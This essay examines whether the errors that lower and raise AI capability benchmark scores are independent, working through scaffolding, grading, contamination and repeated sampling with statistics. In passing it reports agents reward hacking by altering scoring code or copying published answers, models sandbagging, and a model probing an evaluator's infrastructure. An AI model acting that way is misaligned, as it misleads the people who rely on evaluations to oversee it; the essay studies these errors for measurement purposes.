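# Are the errors that raise and lower AI capability scores independent?

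## Errors that raise and lower a capability score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. The usual result is a capability score, which is the share of tasks recorded as passed in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with rules for marking them). The score can err in either direction. A model may fail a task it could have done, because it had poor tools or too little time. It may also pass a task it could not have done, for instance by finding the answer online. Evaluators know both kinds of error well, but it is less clear whether the two are independent. This matters to anyone who hopes that they roughly cancel.

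### How an agent test works

Many current tests concern agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a test of this kind into inputs, execution and outputs. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the inputs are the instructions, a copy of the program, and the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and feedback loops that the evaluator sets up around the model. During execution, the model writes reasoning and then a command, the computer returns a result or an error message, and the model uses that to choose its next command. This loop may run for a handful of steps or for thousands, until the model submits its work or hits a limit on steps, time or money. A grader then judges the submission by comparing it with a stored answer, running automatic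 checks, or asking another language model for a verdict.

In a capability test, the set-up consists of the prompt, tools, access, number of attempts, budget and grader. The same model may get a different score if the set-up changes. Elicitation means finding a set-up that brings out what the model can do. Under-elicitation is the shortfall when the set-up does not bring this out.

### Capability and the two errors

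Let S be the capability score. Let C be the model's capability, the share of the tasks it could do by legitimate means with the best available set-up. The downward error D is the share of tasks within the model's capability that the score does not credit. The upward error U is the share of tasks that the score credits although they lie outside the model's capability. Both D and U are positive sizes, so

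S = C − D + U.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model could do 60 of them. In the test it gets credit for 48 of those 60, so D is 12. It also gets credit for 7 of the 40 tasks it could not do, so U is 7. The score is 60 − 12 + 7 = 55. An evaluator sees only the 55, which fits very different models equally well:

| Capability (C) | Downward error (D) | Upward error (U) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
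| 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 60 | 12 | 7 | 55 |
| 75 | 25 | 5 | 55 |
| 40 | 5 | 20 | 55 |

Grading mistakes contribute to both errors. A false fail, where the grader rejects work that meets the task's intent, adds to D. A false pass, where the grader accepts work that does not meet the task's intent, adds to U only if the task was beyond the model. If the model looked up an answer that it could have worked out, the pass is false but does not inflate the score. Cheating attempts indicate U even less reliably than false passes do, because many attempts fail. Kirgis and colleagues point out that cheating does little to inflate the score if nearly all of it happens on tasks the agent fails anyway.

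### What pushes a score down

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, the step-by-step records of test runs, and sorted the faults they found. They then compared their findings with reports from safety organisations. They list many causes of underestimation, some with large effects.

Weak tools and prompts are the most common cause. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the research group Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. The effect was larger on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Sayash Kapoor reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Yet the slightly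 older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 percentage points better with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code. So the "best available set-up" in the definition of C has to be the best one for the particular model, and testing every model with the same scaffold will not find it.

Limiting how much text a model can read and write has the same effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps each task in one of its cybersecurity suites at 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text). AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this cap, together with a simple scaffold, "artificially lowers success rates". It keeps the cap because without it the latest models pass so many tasks that their results go beyond what the suite can measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always succeeded at five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and at the sixth as well once AISI removed the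 cap.

A model may also decline to do the task. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, Astra scored 63.33%. Counting every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success gives 90.00%. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%, so the treatment of refusals alone determined which side of the line the model fell on. (The higher figure is a ceiling, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong.)

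Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to spot because the model still gives an answer, but a wrong one. Astra's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform. This shows that Astra can sandbag on request, but doesn't show that it does so unasked. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case closer to unprompted sandbagging, in which OpenAI's earlier model o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

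Some tasks are broken. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline portion of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's written policy; eight had ambiguous instructions; and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, 13 agents passed 20.8% of the tasks on all five tries, and this rose to 40.0% when the researchers dropped the faulty tasks. That is about 10.4 of 50 tasks before and 10 of 25 after, so the agents had passed almost none of the faulty tasks on all five tries.

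Lastly, a grader can be too strict. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from the research non-profit METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that over-strict grading lowered Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 17%. According to Kapoor's post, CORE-Bench's makers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a statistical range around their own results. Where the three runs agreed exactly, the range had zero width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks allowed more than one reasonable reading. After the team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth that was no longer reproducible, the score rose from 78% to 95%, so the 17% is in percentage points. If 95% is the model's true capability, the original score of 42% was 53 points too low, and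 about two thirds of that error came from the scaffold.

### What pushes a score up

Contamination is a model's exposure to test tasks or their solutions, in training or during the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 publicly known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warns that exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the result. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but reached the goal by using a different published flaw that it recalled.

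An unintended solution, also called cheating or reward hacking, passes a test by a method that the test's designer meant to exclude. In the logs, some agents found published answers on the web, some read a bug's fix in the later history of the program they were supposed to repair, and some altered the scoring code so that it reported success. In a milder example, an agent "reproduced" a scientific figure by reading a description of it in the accompanying files, without running the analysis. Kirgis and colleagues classify all of these as overestimation.

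A lenient grader can raise a score without any exploit by the model. Kapoor mentions that τ-Bench once counted empty responses as successes. Broken tasks have also held scores down on τ-Bench, so the same benchmark has had errors in both directions.

### An error relative to what?

These labels mean little until the evaluator has said what the test is for. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the evaluator's intent as the standard in its November 2025 background note on cheating in evaluations. The validity of a measurement depends on whether the model passed in a way the test was meant to measure, not on whether it broke an explicit rule or should have known better.

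This makes U depend on the target. An agent that breaks into the grader during a programming test has shown nothing about its programming ability, so its pass is an upward error. In a hacking test, the same break-in may be among the best evidence the evaluator gets. The Decoder reports that a model at AISI, given a cybersecurity task that a misconfiguration had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI said it might have worked against weaker defences. Evaluators would have learned a fair amount about the model from a pass obtained that way, even though it would have been worthless as a score on the task.

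Some people go further and argue that any success shows capability, however the agent achieved it. Kirgis and colleagues grant that shortcuts reveal some capability, possibly an important one. But they reply that benchmarks are meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and an agent that depended on a leaked answer will not repeat its success where the answer is unavailable. This seems right for most tests, but it does not settle cases like Astra's substituted flaw. That pass belongs in U if the test is meant to measure the ability to exploit a given flaw, but arguably in C if it is meant to measure the ability to break into that software by any means.

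The downward error also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues note that a tight token budget distorts a test of what an agent can do in general, but is part of what is being measured if the test is of one model with one scaffold and one budget. C here assumes the best available set-up, so a shortage of tokens counts towards D.

### Two ways of living with the errors

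An evaluator who knows that a score contains both errors but can't measure either may net them, which means assuming they cancel and reporting the resulting score. The case for netting is reasonable because errors do occur in both directions, often within one benchmark, and a reader who hears only about cheating, or only about weak scaffolds, will correct too far. If the errors are independent, there is also no particular reason to expect U to be large where D is small.

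The January 2026 revision of METR's task suite gives the argument some support. METR uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR (2026) removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

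It is a weak test, though. METR added 73 tasks at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the repairs. The old intervals were also very wide, running from 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5. And a suite can look stable overall while its estimates for particular models shift a good deal. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, which may account for much of these shifts.

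The corrections to τ-Bench and CORE-Bench also give the argument little support, because both began with failures. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost no agent passed, and told their automated judges to skip any run already marked as a success. Kapoor's team checked the tasks that remained unsolved. Searches like these find false fails and miss false passes, so they establish that D was large but provide almost no evidence about U.

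Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually treat the score as a floor. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that once a system has completed a task, "we know for certain the AI system can do at least this much". OpenAI similarly wrote in its September 2026 system card for Astra that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". It reasoned that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds might bring out more.

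Those are all reasons to think that D is above zero, but none is evidence about U. Because S = C − D + U, the score is at or below the capability only when U is no larger than D, which the lower-bound claim assumes. The same system card contains the warning about the inflated ExploitBench score. OpenAI did build a second version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. That result is evidence about U, which the general lower-bound claim lacks.

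Descriptions of capability scores as bounds are inconsistent. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that should yield an upper bound, a number that the model will not exceed on some measure of risk once it is in use. For an upper bound, a little upward error is harmless and may even help, so the main concern is downward error. For a lower bound, the main concern is upward error.

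Netting and the lower bound both depend on an assumption about how D and U relate, and the most obvious way to improve a test makes that assumption less reliable. Suppose an evaluator gives the model in the earlier example a larger budget and better tools, and its score rises from 55 to 65. D may have fallen by 10. Or D may have fallen by 4 and U risen by 6, because a model with more time and wider access also has more chances to find a leaked answer or a flaw in the grader. The score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the choices that reduce D also tend to increase U.

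## What correlation does to the sum of two errors

A link between D and U does not change the average gap between the score and the capability. The net error is U − D, the amount by which the score exceeds the capability. If E[ ] stands for the average over everything the evaluator is unsure about, then

E[U − D] = E[U] − E[D].

The mean of the two errors' sum is the sum of their means, however strongly the errors depend on each other, so an evaluator who knows both means can calculate the average net error. If the 12 and 7 points in the earlier example are averages for the set-up, the errors lower the score by 5 points on average, and a score of 55 suggests a capability of 60.

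Grading errors offer a case where this works. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on live software tools, and human annotators judged one model's runs a second time. Of 975 judgments, the automatic scorer had passed 514. The annotators rejected 26 of those passes and accepted 230 runs that the scorer had failed, and 514 − 26 + 230 = 718, which is the number they passed in all. The share of passes rises from 52.7% to 73.6%. It makes no difference whether the false passes and false fails had a common cause, because both counts come from the same runs. (The correction covers grading only. A run that the annotators failed may still concern a task that the model could do with better tools.)

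Even if the two errors are independent, we need their means to know how far off the score is on average. If the downward error D averages 20 points and the upward error U averages 5, the score is 15 points too low on average.

### The spread of the net error

Correlation matters once the evaluator asks how far the net error may lie from its average. Let u be the amount by which U differs from its mean, and d the same for D. The net error then differs from its own mean by u − d, whose square is u² + d² − 2ud. Averaging gives

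Var(U − D) = Var(U) + Var(D) − 2 Cov(U, D).

The variance, Var, is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product ud. It is positive when a large U tends to come with a large D. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation r, which lies between −1 and +1.

This is a special case of the rule in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to uncertainty in measurement. For a result y computed from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the rule is

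u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where u( ) is a standard deviation, cᵢ is how much y changes per unit of xᵢ, and the second sum runs over every pair of inputs. Capability is S + D − U, so c is +1 for D and −1 for U, and the covariance term gets its minus sign from their product.

JCGM states that the shorter formula, without the second sum, is valid only for uncorrelated inputs, and gives an example where it fails. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Any error in the standard shifts all ten the same way, so their total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm, but the shorter formula gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm.

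An error shared by two measurements makes their sum less accurate but partly cancels in their difference. METR (2026) notes in a January post on the limits of its time horizons that the error bars on comparisons between models are somewhat narrower than those on single models, because the models' results are correlated. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, for example, both models look better, and the gap between them changes less than either model's score.

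D and U are both measured as positive sizes, so their correlation is negative if more effort shrinks D and enlarges U. The last term of the variance formula then adds to the total, and the net error varies more than it would if D and U were independent. (Recording the downward error as a negative number makes the correlation positive but doesn't change the spread.) Independence isn't enough for the errors to cancel reliably in each result, rather than just on average. That requires a strong positive correlation, so that a large D comes with a large U.

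### A score of 50 and a threshold of 60

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of a dangerous capability, and the developer must add safeguards if the true capability is above 60. Having seen the score and studied the test, the evaluator believes that D and U each have a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 4. The mean net error is zero, so 50 remains the best estimate whatever the correlation. The true capability is above 60 if D exceeds U by more than 10 points. If the two errors are jointly normal, meaning that each error and every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve, the chances of this are as follows.

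| Correlation between D and U | Standard deviation of the net error | Chance that capability exceeds 60 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8.0 | 10.6% |
| −0.8 | 7.6 | 9.4% |
| 0 | 5.7 | 3.9% |
| +0.8 | 2.5 | 0.004% |
| +1 | 0 | 0% |

The figure for independence comes from a variance of 16 + 16 = 32, whose square root is 5.7. At −0.8 the covariance is −0.8 × 4 × 4 = −12.8, and the variance rises to 32 + 25.6 = 57.6. (A bell curve with these numbers puts 0.6% of its weight on errors below zero, which is impossible for a size, but this barely affects the results.)

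An evaluator who assumes the errors are independent would put the risk that the model is over the threshold at about 1 in 26. If the correlation is actually −0.8, the risk is nearer 1 in 11. Even a weak correlation can change the decision. If the developer tolerates a 5% risk, the model passes when the errors are independent but fails once the correlation is below about −0.16.

Lower bounds become less reliable by the same amount. By symmetry, the capability is as likely to be under 40 as over 60, so a claim that the model can do "at least 40" is wrong 3.9% of the time if the errors are independent and 9.4% of the time if their correlation is −0.8.

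### When the correlation is unknown

An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation still knows that the standard deviation of the net error lies between 4 − 4 = 0 and 4 + 4 = 8. Trying every correlation from −1 to +1 gives a worst result of 10.6%, which is the true maximum only if the errors are jointly normal. Joint normality is a stronger condition than each error being normal by itself.

If the errors need not be jointly normal, the maximum chance that the capability exceeds 60 doubles. When D is at most 15 and U is at least 5, D − U is at most 10, so the capability can exceed 60 only if D is above 15 or U is below 5. Each of these has a 10.56% chance, so the chance that at least one happens is at most their sum, 21.1%. The chance of exceeding 60 can reach this figure, but only if roughly the highest fifth of D values coincides with the lowest fifth of U values and, within that group,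 larger values of D go with larger values of U.

Schneider (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum*, derived the general formula for normal variables, which gives the same 21.1%. The problem goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, who asked how much the distribution of a sum can vary when only the distributions of its parts are known. According to Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, Makarov and Rüschendorf independently solved it in 1982. Zhang and Richardson prove that tightening the bounds requires further information, although in some cases no joint distribution quite reaches them. If the evaluator knows only the means and standard deviations, and not whether the distributions are normal, the maximum chance of a capability of 60 or more rises to 39%.

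Knowing that two errors have zero correlation can help less than one would expect. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues computed bounds for the sum of two numbers, each drawn evenly from 1 to 25, in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories. Assuming zero correlation barely narrowed the bounds, and did not narrow them in the tails. Zero correlation is a much weaker condition than independence, because many patterns of dependence also produce a correlation of zero.

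Knowing the sign of the correlation helps only a little. "D and U move in opposite directions" can be defined to mean that a high D and a low U occur together at least as often as they would under independence, wherever the cutoffs for "high" and "low" are set. For this case, Ferson and colleagues' formula lowers the maximum in the threshold example only from 21.1% to 20.0%.

Ferson and colleagues also object to assuming independence just because there is no evidence of dependence. For the model with a score of 50, an evaluator who has no such evidence can justify "at most 21%" but not "3.9%". The wide bound may be of little use for a decision, but it shows how much of the smaller number's precision came from assuming independence.

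### Four correlations with different signs

A correlation between D and U means little unless we specify what varies, which could be the set-up, the task, the model or the evaluator's belief about a single result.

| What varies | What could link the errors | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The set-up, for one model | A larger budget helps with legitimate work and with shortcuts | Negative |
| The task, within one test | A single task cannot carry both errors | Negative for single tasks, either sign for groups of tasks |
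| The model, in one set-up | A model may suit the scaffold badly and also have seen many of the tasks | Either, possibly positive |
| The evaluator's belief about one result | The score is fixed, so a larger D needs a larger U or a higher C | Positive from this cause, negative if the doubt is about the set-up |

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared graders that use a language model to check an agent's work against a list of criteria, and found a case where one kind of error fell while the other rose. When one grader ran on GPT-6.1 Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, it made 92.3 fewer wrong acceptances and 155.0 more wrong rejections in each pass through the data. A combined measure of accuracy showed no clear difference between the two versions. But both changes lower the score, so the grader marked about 247 fewer criteria as met.

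For single tasks, the correlation is negative by definition, because no task can count towards both errors. With D at 12 and U at 7 out of 100 tasks, it is −0.10, which gives no information about causes. A group of tasks, however, can have both a large D and a large U. If the instructions are vague and the checks are loose, a capable model may fail some of the tasks and an incapable one may pass others.

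Correlations between models can have the opposite sign from correlations between set-ups. The figures below are invented.

| | D | U |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, small budget | 8 | 2 |
| Model A, large budget | 4 | 6 |
| Model B, small budget | 18 | 10 |
| Model B, large budget | 14 | 14 |

For each model, the larger budget lowers D by 4 and raises U by 4. But Model B has more of both errors at either budget, and the correlation over all four rows is +0.66. An evaluator who compares models would conclude that the errors tend to offset each other, while one who varies the budget would find that they reinforce each other.

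In psychology, a correlation across people can differ from the correlation within one person. People who answer quickly also tend to answer more accurately, but any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013, *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*). *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* traces such differences to a shared resource. If two aspects of performance both draw on it, people who have more of the resource do better on both, even though the two need not rise together within one person. Averaging can hide the relation within individuals. In an artificial dataset from *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017), ten people each contribute five pairs of measurements. The correlation within people is 0.96, but it drops to 0.13 after averaging each person's results. A leaderboard with one row per model likewise cannot show what happens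 to D and U when the set-up changes.

There is little direct evidence on D and U across models. AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, though every model it analyzed sometimes tried. This finding covers only attempts, which are a poor guide to U, and does not cover D.

The threshold example depends on the evaluator's own belief, and here the score itself creates a correlation. Suppose the evaluator starts out regarding C, D and U as independent. Once the score is in, C − D + U has to equal S, and a larger D then requires a larger U or a higher C. If the beliefs are normal, the covariance after seeing the score is

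Cov(D, U | S) = Var(D) Var(U) / [Var(C) + Var(D) + Var(U)],

which is always positive. With initial standard deviations of 4 for each error and 10 for C, the correlation comes to 0.14. If the evaluator already knew C to within a standard deviation of 4, it comes to 0.5. So this cause helps the netting argument only to the extent that the evaluator had a good idea of the capability before running the test. Doubt about the conditions of the test works in the opposite direction.

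### Replacing a correlation with its cause

JCGM describes a way to remove some correlations. If a laboratory uses the same thermometer to correct two readings, the thermometer's error makes the two corrections correlated. Entering the thermometer's calibration as a separate input removes that correlation.

An evaluator can do the same with a feature of the set-up. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model could reach the web during a test. Without the web, the model lacks manuals that it would legitimately use, so D averages 13 and U averages 7. With the web, it has the manuals but may also find answers, so D averages 7 and U averages 13. Within each case, the errors are independent and normal, each with a variance of 7.

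Across both cases, each error has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, as in the threshold example. Of its variance of 16, 7 comes from variation within the cases and 9 from the difference between them. The covariance is −9, so the correlation is −0.56, all of it due to uncertainty about the web. The chance that capability exceeds 60 is 7.1%.

Now suppose the evaluator checks the logs. The chance doubles to 14% if the model had no web access and falls to 0.001% if it had access. In both cases the correlation disappears and the means change. An evaluator who knows the set-up therefore mainly needs the two means for that set-up. A strong correlation across set-ups is a sign that means from a different set-up will be wrong.

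### Corrections that do not carry over

Evaluators often measure an error once and apply the correction elsewhere. The rubric-grading comparison shows how this can go wrong. With Gemini 3 Flash, the grader's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were almost equal in number, at a ratio of 1.03, so an evaluator who checked only that case would have seen no need for a correction. But with GPT-6.1 Sol, the ratio was 0.08, or about twelve wrong rejections for every wrong acceptance.

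The correction may not even carry over between parts of the same benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined a second grading of stored runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. The agents' actions were the same, but the grader either used new criteria or rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools. Scores on the airline tasks changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, while scores on the telecom tasks fell by as much as 82 points. An evaluator who had looked only at the airline tasks would have judged the problem minor and might not have known whether to adjust scores up or down.

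The same grader can also treat models differently. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which agent had produced them. For an agent that fails 60 tasks in 100, that is the difference between about 3 undeserved points and about 11. Some of this spread is noise, and the rest is hard to predict from an agent's strength. On a given task, the failures of strong agents are more convincing. But weak agents fail more of the tasks that other agents can solve, and judges seem more inclined to accept failures on those. (This second tendency appeared in all 15 evaluators, but after adjustment for agent and benchmark it was clearly above zero in only four.)

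Correcting an error can raise one model's score and lower another's. METR (2026) describes such a case in a March post on the assumptions behind its time horizons. METR fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against task length for each model, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Until March, the calculation mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and overstates the horizon. Most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so a flatter curve understates it. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Applying the same cut to weak models would have made their estimates worse.

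### Errors that do not add

Two faults interact if the size of one's effect depends on whether the other is present. This differs from correlation because faults can interact without occurring together more often than they would by chance.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* describes one way the two errors can interact. In an interactive test, the grader runs when the conversation ends, which happens when the agent or the simulated user does something specific, such as calling a particular tool. If a scaffold ends conversations in some other way, the grader may never run. The benchmark then usually records a failure, and a lenient grader cannot inflate the score because nothing was graded.

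Suppose a model can do 60 of 100 tasks, and it does those 60 properly but hands in bad work on the other 40. A strict grader accepts only the good work, while a lenient one also accepts a quarter of the bad work. A faulty scaffold leaves half of the good work and half of the bad work ungraded.

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Working scaffold | 60 | 70 |
| Faulty scaffold | 30 | 35 |

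Taken separately, the lenient grader adds 10 points and the faulty scaffold removes 30, which suggests a score of 40 with both faults. The actual score is 35, because the grader adds only 5 points when the scaffold is faulty. The equation S = C − D + U still holds (60 − 30 + 5 = 35), but an evaluator who measured U with the working scaffold would have put it at 10. JCGM makes a related point about its general rule, which treats each input's effect as linear and needs extra terms when that is a poor approximation.

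Improving a model's results on individual tasks can lower a figure computed from them. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be much steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. So if some of those failures had been grading mistakes, correcting them would have lowered the estimate, and an evaluator who raised the horizon to make up for them would have moved it the wrong way. With a figure like this, the evaluator has to correct the individual results and fit the curve again.

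## More attempts and longer runs

The simplest way to reduce the downward error is to let the model try again. If a model solves a task on half of its attempts, a test with one attempt misses that ability half the time, and a test with 20 attempts almost never does. But more attempts also make it more likely that an imperfect grader will accept bad work.

### From one attempt to twenty

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks that are easy for a model and 50 that are hard. On an easy task, each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and accepted by the grader, and a 1% chance of being wrong but still accepted. On a hard task, these chances are 1% and 3%. The model keeps trying until it passes or runs out of attempts, and it passes if the grader accepts any attempt.

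Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and b the chance that it is bad and accepted. The grader rejects a single attempt with probability 1 − a − b and, if attempts are independent, rejects all N of them with probability (1 − a − b)ᴺ. When it does accept one, that attempt is correct with probability a/(a + b), whether it was the first or the nineteenth. So

chance of a correct pass = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᴺ],

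and the chance of a false pass is the same expression with b/(a + b) in front. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and extends it to attempts by several different models.

With one attempt per task, the model gets 25.5 correct passes and 2.0 false ones. With 20 attempts, it gets 56.0 and 21.9, so the false share of all passes rises from 7% to 28%. Within any one task, however, the false share is a/(a + b), which does not depend on the number of attempts, N, because every attempt has the same odds. The share stays at 1 in 51 on an easy task and 3 in 4 on a hard one.

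As the number of attempts grows, new passes come increasingly from hard tasks. On the first attempt, 25.5 of the 27.5 passes are on easy tasks. By the tenth, the model has passed nearly all the easy tasks, so almost every new pass is on a hard task, where three passes in four are false. Going from 10 attempts to 20 adds 11.2 points to the score, and 8.4 of those points come from false passes.

To get D and U from this, we need to define which tasks the model "can do". Suppose it can do a task if it succeeds on at least half of its attempts, so that C is 50. Then D is the number of easy tasks without a pass, and U is the number of hard tasks with one, including any passed by luck.

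| Attempts | Correct passes | False passes | Score (S) | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 24.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 44.7 | 5.2 | 49.9 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 7.9 | 57.8 | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 13.5 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| 20 | 56.0 | 21.9 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

The model's score is 22.5 points too low with one attempt, nearly correct with three because the errors cancel, and 27.9 points too high with 20. An evaluator who compared the score with the true value only at three attempts could wrongly conclude that the errors generally cancel.

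The cut-off of one half matters a lot. If "can do" included any task that the model would eventually get right, C would be 100, U would be zero, and every score in the table would be too low. There would still be false passes, but they would be on tasks that the model could have done.

The example has only two levels of difficulty, but real benchmarks have many. Iyengar describes a small Llama model that solves a set of 128 mathematics problems with an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. A lenient grader would inflate the score mainly by accepting wrong answers to those 44.

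The damage depends on b. In formal mathematics, a proof checker does not accept invalid proofs, so b is zero and extra attempts can only help. With any other grader, N attempts produce on average at most N times as many false passes as a single attempt. A few attempts with a good grader therefore do little harm, but hundreds may do a lot.

### What repeated sampling found

The idea goes back to a debate about whether weak models could match strong ones by making many attempts and using automatic tests to pick one that works. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued that false passes put a ceiling on how well this can work. They used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval and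 50 on MBPP, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran the thorough tests on them.

Many solutions that passed the original tests failed further tests. One problem asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to models solving the easy problems within a few tries, which leaves problems where false passes are more likely.

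Stroebl and colleagues also built a model with easy and hard tasks, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. It assumes the tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. In this model, the share of passing solutions that are wrong rises from 16% with one attempt to 28% with ten. The observed rise varied a lot, from steep for Llama 3.1 70B to gradual for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

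They point out that they would not have seen the problem if they had used the original tests both to select solutions and to score them. Most benchmarks have only one grader and no better one to check it against, so a false pass counts as a success in the score.

The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check each step of solutions that an automatic grader had marked correct from the final answer alone. They varied the number of samples, up to 256 per problem in some tests. Both the automatic and the manual accuracy generally rose with more samples, but the gap between them persisted, so the extra samples brought out real ability without eliminating the false passes.

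A gap that persists is weaker evidence than one that grows. In most of these tests, a reward model trained to score solutions helped choose the one solution to be graded, so more samples did not necessarily mean more chances to fool the grader. Wang and colleagues also looked at pass@N, which credits a problem if any of N solutions has the right answer, as in the worked example, and found a substantially higher false share. The way an evaluator turns many attempts into one result may therefore matter as much as the number of attempts.

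Not all of these false passes belong in U. In one, a model needed the whole-number part of 1 + ∛2 + ∛4. It calculated the sum as 3.32 instead of 3.85, but still gave the right answer, 3. A model that had set up the problem correctly could probably have done the sum correctly too. In another, Llama 3.1 70B listed the steps it would take on a competition problem, carried out none of them, and gave the correct answer, 245. This pass isn't evidence that it could solve the problem. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, which are now the norm, so the size of the effect may have changed.

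### Longer runs on one task

An agent can also benefit from a larger budget within a single attempt, by testing and revising its work for hours. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects programming agents. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, whose reference solution is about 1,500 lines long, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Held-out tests then check the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping records separately, and a held-out test might need all three in one query. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

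Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Their held-out scores were much lower, especially on large projects. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper's summary says 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fitted trend explains only about a fifth of the variation, so code size is a rough guide to the gap.

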